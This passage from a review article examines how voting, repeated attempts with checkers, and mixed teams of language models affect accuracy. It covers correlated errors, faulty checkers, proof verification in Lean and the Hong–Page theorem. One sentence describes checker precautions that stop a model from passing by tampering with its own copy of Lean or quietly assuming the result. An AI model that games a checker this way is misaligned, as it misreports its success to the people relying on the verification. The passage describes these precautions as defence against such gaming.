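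In this comparison, the two reasoning models were also the strongest of the 13, so reasoning is not the only difference. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also often hit the 1,024-token limit before finishing, including on 44% of the competition problems. Voting can still get such a question right if some of the copies finish in time, which may have inflated that model's gain.

Two studies tested voting with Qwen 2.5 7B on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. When the model gave its answer first, at a temperature of 0.7, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a vote of 30 copies scored 29.3%, against 29.8% for one copy. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had a version of the same model reason first at the same temperature, and a vote of 64 copies raised its score from 34.2% to 36.9%. This fits the explanation only weakly, because the whole gain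 came from 47 of the questions. On the other 151, which Bahuguna had reserved for the main test, voting made no difference to this model.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment, using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the weights. Each model answered every question eight times. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On MATH-500, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. When wrong answers match, a correct answer given by only a minority of the copies is less likely to win a vote.

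But reasoning also cut the share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right, from 37% to 14%, and Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel. In a wider comparison on MATH-500, an eight-way vote added 1.1 points for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four others. The reasoning models had less room to improve, though, and voting recovered about a quarter of the points that a single answer missed in both groups.

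The two papers are compatible if "reasoning off" still allowed some reasoning. That seems likely, because Althoubi's models wrote longer responses to harder mathematics problems in either mode. If so, voting helps more when models write out some working than when they answer immediately, but there is little sign that a longer chain of reasoning increases the benefit further.

Althoubi also tested whether giving confident answers more weight helps. None of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set did significantly better than an equal vote. The weighted and equal votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time.

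### Why a higher temperature did not help

Raising the temperature can make copies agree less without improving their vote. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.2 to 1.0. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation among copies fell from 0.97 to 0.80 and the coverage of 30 copies rose from 33.3% to 47.5%, but the vote's score fell from 30.8% to 29.3%.

The temperature formula in the first section explains this result, because changing the temperature never changes how the candidate tokens rank by probability. If a model begins its response with the letter of its answer, the most probable letter is the same at every temperature. A large vote will return that letter even at a higher temperature, where more of the votes go to other letters.

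This argument is not exact for longer answers, because many different chains of tokens can lead to the same result. On GSM-Hard, the number of distinct answers among 30 copies rose from 3.3 to 13.0, but the vote's score rose only from 10% to 11%. These tests cover one small model that answers before reasoning, with a single run at each temperature. For a model that reasons first, a temperature near zero might well remove differences that voting needs.

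### Estimates

Averaging did not do much better than voting. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave ten of the models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody would know offhand, and averaged the logarithms of the copies' estimates. One copy came within a factor of ten of the reference answer on 31.6% of the problems, and a team of 30 did so on 33.4%. The average error fell from 1.84 powers of ten for one copy to 1.73 for five (about 6% lower) and 1.71 for 30.

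The formula b² + σ²/N from the previous section explains these numbers. A model's bias varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 1.96 powers of ten, while repeated estimates of the same quantity had a standard deviation of only 0.75. Squaring these gives 3.84 and 0.56, so bias made up about 87% of the squared error, and even unlimited copies could remove only the other 13%. That would reduce the error itself by about 7%, because the square root of 0.87 is 0.93. A team of 30 had already achieved nearly all of this reduction.

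One problem was to estimate how far a line would reach if everyone in Australia joined hands. The reference answer is about 46,000 km. Four of five copies of Qwen 2.5 7B answered between 2,500 and 4,000 km, and the fifth answered 25,000 km. All five multiplied the population by an arm span, but four then reported a figure about a tenth of their own product. The team's average was about 4,500 km, and additional copies would probably have made the same error.

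Qwen3 8B's biases roughly cancel out over a whole test, but its copies' errors still had a correlation of 0.95, and averaging five copies' estimates reduced the error by just 2.2%. In tests on four models, raising the temperature increased the spread of the estimates by 30 to 70% but didn't change accuracy.

Some of the reference answers are clearly wrong, including one that puts the number of a person's ancestors at 2 × 10^90. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore repeated the analysis without the 144 problems on which the models' median estimate differed from the reference by a factor of more than 1,000. Scores rose to 40.9% for one copy and 43.6% for 30, and bias still made up 82% of the squared error. The filter probably also removed some problems on which the reference was right and the models shared a large error, so the true share of bias may be somewhat higher than 82%.

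### Stronger models and harder questions

Fortuna and Bertalanič's models are small by current standards, and most of them answered in a way that limits how much voting can help. Gains were also small in tests of larger commercial models, but partly because those models already got almost everything right.

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) sampled five answers to each of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Voting raised the scores of six leading 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Two much smaller models, which scored around 60%, gained 3.9 and 4.9 points. Ku describes the leading models' errors as deterministic because a model that got a question wrong typically gave the same wrong answer all five times.

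GPT-5's results don't fit that description very well. Its apparent gain from voting may mostly reflect which single run served as the baseline. Its first answers were wrong on 28 questions, and the vote corrected 18 of them without adding a new error, for a score of 99.0%. But a separate single run on the same questions scored 98.8%. Switching on GPT-5's reasoning raised its score on these questions by 3.4 points, twice as much as the vote did.

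Other results are similar. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that taking 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6%, using about 15 times as many tokens. Another model picked the most consistent answer, instead of software counting votes. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that, on a sample of 93 legal-document items, a vote of three calls raised the score of Gemini 3.5 Flash by 0.36 points and lowered the score of a system called Jev by about a point. With so few items, neither change means much. These results don't settle how much voting would help today's strongest models on questions they often get wrong.

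Voting can gain more on hard questions, but it can also lose more. In Bahuguna's experiment on GPQA Diamond, voting raised the average score of Qwen 2.5 7B by 2.7 points and that of Llama 3 8B by 4.0 points. It lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama, but the average still rose because the gains on other questions were larger. For example, a large vote gains 60 points on a question that a copy gets right 40% of the time if the three wrong options get 20% each, but loses only 15 points on a question that a copy gets right 15% of the time if another answer is more common.

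*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports the same kind of loss for two small OpenAI models. On GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 nano got right about 13% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by 9 points. On questions where single answers from GPT-4.1 mini were right only about 5% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by 5 points, to almost zero.

Chen and colleagues' theory predicts such losses, but the rise and fall in the overall score is harder to find. Bahuguna confirmed that GPQA Diamond has the required mixture of easy and hard questions, but saw no decline with more votes. On the 151 reserved questions, Qwen's score stayed within about half a point across all team sizes. Fortuna and Bertalanič's averages for separate copies also level off without falling noticeably. A decline seems to require an unusual distribution of difficulty, with many questions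 on which the right answer is a close second to a wrong one.

In other cases, voting clearly helped. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) reports that a small model's score on 200 MATH-500 problems rose from 59% to 67.5% with 32 samples. In *OMIBench* (2026), a test of olympiad-level questions that involve several images, scores kept rising up to 16 samples, with each doubling adding roughly the same amount. The model that does best on single calls isn't always the best one to copy. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) describes a model that did worse than another on single calls but better after voting.

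Copies may make the same error even when each gets a differently worded question. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) examined questions that models answered consistently but wrongly, and presented each in three variants, for example with the options reordered or the text paraphrased. In 78% of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three.

### Answers that are hard to count

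Voting requires software to recognise when answers are the same, which is easy for letters and numbers. For long written answers, the small-model study that measured a gain of 8.5 points in mathematics found no reliable improvement, even though its method grouped answers by meaning.

Voting on actions poses a similar problem. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) had a model propose several possible next steps on a website and carried out the most popular one. On one benchmark, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one proposal to 15.1% with 20, probably because proposals for the same action were worded differently and split the vote, letting a worse action win. Matching equivalent actions better might fix this, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that most of the proposals share.

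Voting on whole attempts has also had disappointing results. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on long tasks such as web research and software repair. Going from one attempt to four raised coverage, the share of tasks that at least one attempt solves, by about half. Selecting an answer by majority vote or by the models' own judgment fell short of that coverage, and in some cases the selected answers got worse with more attempts.

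## Many attempts with a way to check the answers

A vote returns the right answer only if more copies give it than give any other answer. With a checker that recognises right answers, one correct attempt out of N is enough.

If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N from the first section gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. A vote would almost never pick an answer that rare. For a whole set of problems, with p_k again the chance that one attempt solves problem k,

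coverage = 1 − average of (1 − p_k)^N.

A single instance could reach the same coverage with the same number of tokens by making the attempts one after another, each in a fresh context. With a matched budget, then, the advantage of independent copies is that they finish sooner.

### How coverage grows

A model's average success rate is a poor guide to its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in a given number of attempts, because problems differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 competition mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, its coverage with ten attempts would be 96%. Its actual coverage is 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the problems.

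With many attempts, the hardest problems determine how fast coverage grows. If p_k, the chance that one attempt solves problem k, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, then the average of (1 − p_k)^N, the expected share of problems unsolved after N attempts, is 1/(N + 1). Nine attempts then leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and reducing that to 1% takes 99. If every p_k were 50%, nine attempts would leave only 0.2% unsolved.

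*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The logarithm of coverage was often roughly a × N^b, where N is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted to the data. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, one open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model also solved more bugs than single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6% compared with 26.7%) and cost less in total ($10.80 compared with $51).

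But repetition can't help with a problem that a model has practically no chance of solving. In the same study, the Pythia family of small models solved none of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

Coverage also overstates the actual score unless something can pick out the right answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama 3 8B's coverage of the mathematics problems rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but when voting or learned scoring models chose which answers to submit, accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, to about 41%. Brown and colleagues could measure coverage because they had the answer key.

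### When the checker makes mistakes

In the earlier problem with a 1% success rate, a checker might accept every right answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 attempts, about 100 would be right and 9,900 wrong, so the checker would accept about 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones. Only about 34% of the accepted answers (100 of 298) would be right. More attempts would add right and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion, so they can't raise this figure.

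More generally, let p be the chance that an attempt is right, t the share of right answers that the checker accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability a = tp, and the checker accepts it, right or wrong, with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system submits a random accepted answer, and nothing if there is none, then

chance of submitting a right answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

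The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, and the first is the chance that an accepted answer is right. They multiply because, on a single problem, an accepted answer is as likely to be right on the first attempt as on the hundredth. For the example above, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts | Right answer, perfect checker | Right answer, faulty checker | Wrong answer, faulty checker |
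| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 17.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 31.9% | 63.2% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 33.6% | 66.4% |

With ten attempts, the faulty checker finds nearly as many right answers as the perfect one, but it accepts twice as many wrong answers as right ones. With 100 attempts, it finds only half as many right answers as the perfect checker. For accepted answers to be right 90% of the time, the checker could accept only about one in every 900 wrong answers.

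Rejecting right answers is usually less harmful, because more attempts can make up for it, but that doesn't help when there is only one attempt. Iyengar found that using a language model to check software repairs lowered the success rate of single attempts from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected some repairs that worked.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much an imperfect checker limits the gains from repeated attempts at short programming tasks. They used each task's original tests as the checker, then ran a much larger set of tests to see which accepted programs were correct. One program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often than stronger models'. For many weaker models, an accepted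 program was less likely to be right than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could make them as accurate as GPT-4o.

Accepted programs were also more likely to be wrong when the models made more attempts. The formula describes one problem at a time, so this doesn't contradict it. Models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so programs that pass later come mostly from hard tasks, where right programs are rarer. Assuming a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing is free. *Mining or Synthesis?*, a 2026 paper on mathematical reasoning, had human experts recheck accepted answers and likewise found that the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts needed. So if nobody knows how hard a problem is, an answer that passes on the third attempt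 deserves more trust than one that passes on the 300th.

Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. But stronger models also write fewer wrong programs, so a smaller share of their accepted programs can be wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.

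### Proof checkers, tests and judges

Proof checkers come closest to the perfect checker in the table. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs as code, a small core program called the kernel verifies every step. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests whether AI models can settle open conjectures by Paul Erdős, and it takes further precautions. Its checker, Comparator, compiles each submission in isolation, requires the theorem to match the original statement exactly, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again. These checks stop a model from passing by tampering with its own copy of Lean or by quietly assuming the result.

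Proof checkers such as Lean make it possible to trust proofs that no person has read in full. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude found in November 2026 consists of about 17 million lines of code, with no accompanying paper. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after its release. Proofs in ordinary language are harder to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems. It initially believed its proof for the second was probably correct, but changed its mind after outside experts examined it.

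A proof checker can't check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. For example, one Erdős problem used the word "density", which has several meanings. An AI search using Lean disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. Such mismatches may be uncommon. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that people reviewed all 44 conjectures that the same system had resolved from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and found no errors in the formal statements. A model with a correct argument can also fail because Lean's library lacks a standard result that the argument needs.

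Test suites only cover the cases that somebody thought to include. If the model also writes the tests, they can repeat a misunderstanding in its code. *Verification Trap* (2026) chose among 64 candidate programs using tests that a model wrote after receiving a false premise about the task. On one benchmark, raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 didn't change how often they picked a wrong program when a correct one was available. On another, it reduced that rate by less than 3 percentage points.

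Language models can judge almost any kind of answer, but they accept many wrong ones. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on answers to competition mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the judges' errors are correlated too. Taking the majority verdict from nine calls to randomly chosen judges slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, to 53%. On graduate-level science questions, however, nine calls rejected more of the wrong answers than one call, and raised the final score by 4.8 points when there were 64 candidate answers.

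Judges may do better if they look only at the points where copies disagree. Yang and colleagues split each copy's reasoning into steps and merge matching steps into a tree. Wherever the tree branches, a model compares the next few steps of each branch and picks the better-supported branch. They trained this model on examples with known answers so that it would not simply pick the more popular branch.

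On grade-school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one copy was right, this method recovered the right answer 65% of the time. A judge that read the complete solutions did so 7% of the time, and a vote fails on all such problems by definition. The method can't help when every copy is wrong, and it overturned about 3% of the majorities that were right. Across four benchmarks and four ways of organising the copies, it beat voting by about 3 points on average. The models were small, and for the strongest of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, the gain on grade-school problems was less than a point.

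### How many attempts lie behind results in mathematics

Some products have a built-in mode that makes parallel attempts. Google's Gemini Deep Think, for example, explores several lines of reasoning at once before it answers. Proof checkers and test suites can't settle most of the questions users ask, so such a mode has to choose among its attempts with a less reliable method.

AI companies solved a series of open mathematical problems in 2026 but often published little about failed attempts. In May, OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but the announcement doesn't give its size or the number of failures. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost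 of the tokens needed to find ten more solutions at roughly $2,000, but didn't give the number of attempts. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI acknowledged failing on other major problems without disclosing how many or what those failures cost.

Google DeepMind did give a total for Aletheia, its research system built on Deep Think. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia autonomously solved four open problems in a study of 700 Erdős problems. The same study also counted 13 successes out of 700. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that these include solutions the system found in existing literature, and that some of the 700 problems may not really have been open, so the count is not a success rate for proofs.

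In some of these results, the copies worked together, so they can't be counted as independent attempts. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a prompt from OpenAI that told the model to delegate work to as many as 64 agents. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude raised a proven lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2% in a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic内部神秘模型在黎曼猜想上取得突破*, adds that Claude first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. On a second try, it coordinated about 60 copies for a day and a half, and they reviewed one another's work. According to 吕's *Anthropic没能证明黎曼猜想，但60个子智能体破了科研纪录* (2026), only two of them came up with the key idea. On the second try, Claude also received encouragement from an Anthropic employee and explored the problem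 much more deeply, so comparing the two tries doesn't isolate the effect of using more copies.

The clearest figures come from the Erdős test with Lean, which the research organisation Epoch AI ran on 68 open conjectures. With one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $300 each, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and four other models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then let GPT-6 Astra try most of the conjectures again, often with larger budgets. The total rose to five:

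| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the chance of all 172 failing would be only about 3%. This calculation slightly overstates the evidence, because the 56 include only conjectures that nothing solved. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture, compared with roughly $10,000 in the single-attempt test.

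The increase from two solutions to five depended on longer runs, not just repeated attempts. Each of the three additional solutions cost more than $300, so a $300 limit per attempt would have cut off those runs before they finished. How best to divide a fixed budget between more attempts and longer ones is still an open question for problems this hard.

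## Copies of the best model or a team of different models

An operator running ten attempts at a problem can give all ten to the strongest available model or spread them over several models. Copies of the strongest model score higher on average but tend to fail on the same questions, while the weaker models in a mixed team may fail on different ones. The best-known argument for mixing predates language models and comes from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004). Hong and Page presented a simulation and a theorem in which a randomly selected team beats a team of the best individual performers, and summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability".

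### The Hong–Page theorem

The theorem is about a search for the best of a finite set of solutions. A solver is a fixed rule that takes any starting solution and returns a solution, possibly the same one. Its ability is the average value of what it returns, taken over all starting points. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, spells out ten assumptions behind the theorem, some of which the original paper left implicit. In condensed form they are:

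1. All solvers agree on the value of every solution. No two solutions are equally good, so there is a single best one.
2. A solver never returns a solution worse than its starting point, and running it again on its own result changes nothing.
3. No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
4. At every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool moves to a different one.
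5. One solver has a higher average than all the others.
6. Members of a team take turns at improving the current solution, and the team stops when none of them can change it.
7. An organiser draws solvers at random from an unlimited supply of copies of each.

Romaniega gives a small example with four solutions and three solvers. The last three columns show where each solver goes from each starting point.

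| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best individual, averaging 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others. Together, the three solvers always reach d. From a, for example, solver 1 moves to b, solver 2 moves on to c, and solver 1 finishes at d. A team of only solver 1 copies gets stuck at b, however many copies it has, so its average stays at 0.75.

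According to the theorem, there are numbers N and N1 for which N1 randomly drawn solvers do better than the best N1 of N randomly drawn solvers. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson illustrated the proof with a pool of six solvers and a die. Each throw picks one solver. Fifty throws choose the random team, which has a more than 99.9% chance of including all six solvers, and a team with all six always finds the best solution. The other team is the best 50 solvers from 10,000 throws. Each solver comes up about 1,667 times, so these 50 are almost certainly copies of the same solver. They do no better than one copy, which fails from at least one starting point, so the random team does better.

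### What the premises contribute

The result depends on copies being useless, which the second premise ensures. A deterministic solver that gets stuck stays stuck, and so do its copies. Thompson compares them to house painters who all paint the same wall. The fourth premise guarantees that a team containing every solver never gets stuck short of the best solution. Because all members agree on what counts as better, the team also adopts every improvement, whoever finds it. Finally, the selection method makes "the best team" a team of copies. If repeats weren't allowed, the best six solvers from a pool of six would be the same team as a random six.

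Thompson concludes that the theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions, and that it doesn't apply to hiring, because nobody can draw 10,000 employees from a pool of six applicants. She also found an error in the original paper, which did not require solutions to have different values. If two solutions tie for second place, solvers can move back and forth between them without ever reaching the best one, and the theorem fails.

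Romaniega argues that the theorem needs a solver who can make progress where others can't, which is a kind of ability. Romaniega also drops the clones, makes other assumptions more realistic, and proves a theorem of similar form in which ability outweighs diversity. The two frameworks are very similar but lead to opposite conclusions, which is a good reason not to cite either as proof about real teams. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has cited the original that way in arguing for a more open democracy.

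Still, in the example above, solvers 2 and 3 average 0.81 as a pair, better than any number of copies of solver 1, even though each alone is worse than solver 1. The pair reaches the best solution less often, however, because neither solver can move from c to d. The theorem doesn't guarantee a similar advantage in other pools, since it covers only random teams large enough to include every solver.

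### The simulation and the replies

The simulation in the 2004 paper used a circle of 2,000 points with random values. A solver was a list of three different step sizes from 1 to 20. It tried its steps in turn, moved whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when all three failed. There were 6,840 possible solvers, and a team of ten chosen at random did better than a team of the ten best.

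Thompson reproduced this result but disputed the explanation. Hong and Page rated the diversity of two solvers by how many positions in their lists differed. In one of Thompson's runs, the random team had a total diversity rating of 131 and the best team 120, out of a possible 135. But teams with the maximum rating did worse than a typical random team. She concluded that the simulation demonstrated the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

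Kuehn in 2017 and Singer in 2019 published replies, which according to Romaniega deal mainly with the simulation. Singer defended diversity as the explanation, if it is measured properly. The two teams that Thompson lists support him. A team gets stuck only where none of its members' steps leads higher, so the number of different step sizes in the team matters. The ten best solvers have 10 step sizes between them, while the ten random ones have 19 of the possible 20. With random values, the chance that a point is higher than all of m others is 1/(m + 1), so the best team can get stuck at about one point in 11 and the random team at about one in 20. The original diversity rating doesn't measure this. It counts the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they contain the same steps, and a team with the maximum rating may have only ten step sizes.

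A more serious problem is that "ability" means little on a random landscape. If neighbouring points have unrelated values, a solver that does well on one landscape has mostly been lucky and won't keep its advantage on another. In later simulations with smoother landscapes, where skill could carry over, teams of the best solvers won under otherwise similar conditions, but diverse teams won again when the pool of possible step sizes was larger. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that they do not reliably support the general claim.

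Research on people and animals also suggests that the better choice depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier findings that diversity matters more than ability when groups estimate a quantity, but less on difficult technical problems. The finding about estimates fits the mathematics of averaging, in which biases in opposite directions cancel out.

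### Copies that are not quite identical

In one respect, the theorem applies better to language models than to people, because anyone can run 50 copies of a model. But the theorem assumes that every copy gets stuck at the same point, which makes extra copies useless. Language models sample their answers at random, so a second copy may well get past a point where the first got stuck.

Let q be the chance that one attempt gets past a particular obstacle. In the theorem, q is either 0 or 1 for each solver, but for a language model it can be anything in between. Copies of the best model will therefore eventually get past any obstacle for which q is above zero, so the important question is how many attempts they need.

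Suppose a problem has two hard steps, and a checker confirms each one. Model A gets past the first step 30% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. Model B manages 1% and 5%, so it is much weaker on average. With 20 attempts allowed at each step, the chances are as follows:

| Attempts at each step | First step | Second step | Whole problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 by model A | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
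| 20 by model B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 11.7% |
| 10 by each | 97.4% | 40.7% | 39.7% |

Model A alone would need more than 500 attempts at the second step to match the mixed team there. So mixing models can still help a lot when copies vary, but only if another model has a decent chance at a step where the best one has almost none. If the same steps are hard for both models, the weaker model's attempts are mostly wasted.

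The example also depends on having a reliable checker. With one, as in the theorem, a weak member can waste attempts but can't spoil a good solution. In a vote, a weak member can spoil a good solution because wrong answers count as much as right ones.

### How alike different models' errors are

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers over 350 models. It measured how often two models gave the same answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard, the average across pairs of 71 models was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. On a second set with up to ten options and 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

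Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 points on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the analysis accounted for company, so the models that someone would most want to combine in a mixed team are the ones whose errors overlap most. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

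However, even models with nothing in common would agree on wrong answers more often than chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Some apparent errors are also faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds (2024)* examined more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all 37 models got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

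Forecasts from different models agree even more closely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. With an average correlation of 0.77, the three models have an effective team size of only about 1.2. But part of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an event with a real chance of 20% happens, every forecaster who said 20% is wrong in the same direction.

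Choosing between copies and a mix requires knowing how much less correlated different models are than copies. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation r used earlier for copies, which is how strongly models tend to be right and wrong on the same questions. Among 15 recent models, it averaged 0.46 on a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one, MMLU-Pro. Repeated answers from a single strong model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for different models of similar quality. Different models therefore share fewer failures than copies, but they are far from independent.

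### Questions that every model gets wrong

A vote or any other selection method can only return an answer that some member gave. A mixed team's score therefore can't exceed its coverage, which is the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly.

Chen shows that correlations between pairs of models don't determine this ceiling. Three models could each be wrong on half the questions, with any two of them both wrong on a quarter. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on an eighth of the questions, so the ceiling is 87.5%. If exactly two models are wrong on three quarters of the questions and none on the rest, the three never fail together and the ceiling is 100%. If exactly one is wrong on three quarters of the questions and all three are wrong on the rest, the ceiling is 75%. The pairwise correlations are the same in all three cases.

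In practice, large pools of models fail together more often than the pairs suggest. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on about 2% of the problems. They actually failed together on 5.2%. Only 17 problems lie behind that figure, so it is imprecise, and some of them may have faulty reference answers. The results for three subjects were:

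| Question set | Models | Best model | At least one model right | All models wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 of 330 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 of 63 |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 of 130 |

Guessing explains the perfect coverage in science, where each question was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. The questions had four options, so even if every model guessed at random, all 52 would miss a given question only about once in three million times. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for free answers, there were 10 that no model got right.

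The same caution applies to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, slightly below the 98.7% expected if all 15 had guessed independently. The paper interprets the result as showing that the models collectively know the answers, but coverage on multiple-choice tests is very weak evidence that a mixed team has knowledge that its best member lacks.

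### Personas and the claim that two agents match sixteen

An easier way to vary a team is to give copies of one model different personas, such as "expert mathematician" and "careful logician". In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared this with using different models. They tested teams of 2 to 16 members on seven benchmarks, using three small open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). Their main result is that two diverse agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones.

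The claim is based on scores of 67.7% for two voters with different models and personas and 65.3% for sixteen plain copies. The second score is an average over the three models, so the comparison is with copies of a typical model, not the best one. Two voters also have no majority when they disagree, so their score depends partly on how the system breaks ties.

Personas alone added very little in this comparison. The best score at any team size was 66.0% with personas and 65.5% without. Mixing models without personas raised it to 71.5%, and doing both raised it to 76.9%. Copies can word their reasoning differently and still make the same mistakes. On a set of school science questions, Yang and colleagues also measured how much the members' written reasoning differed. Personas made the texts more varied than different models did, but raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared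 with 2.5 points for different models.

Only for a set of 126 formal-logic questions is it possible to compare the mix with each model separately. These are the scores for voting:

| Team | 8 voters, plain | 8 voters, personas | 16 voters, plain | 16 voters, personas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen copies | 43.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 50.0% |
| Llama copies | 41.3% | 52.4% | 42.9% | 54.8% |
| Mistral copies | 32.5% | 37.3% | 42.1% | 41.3% |
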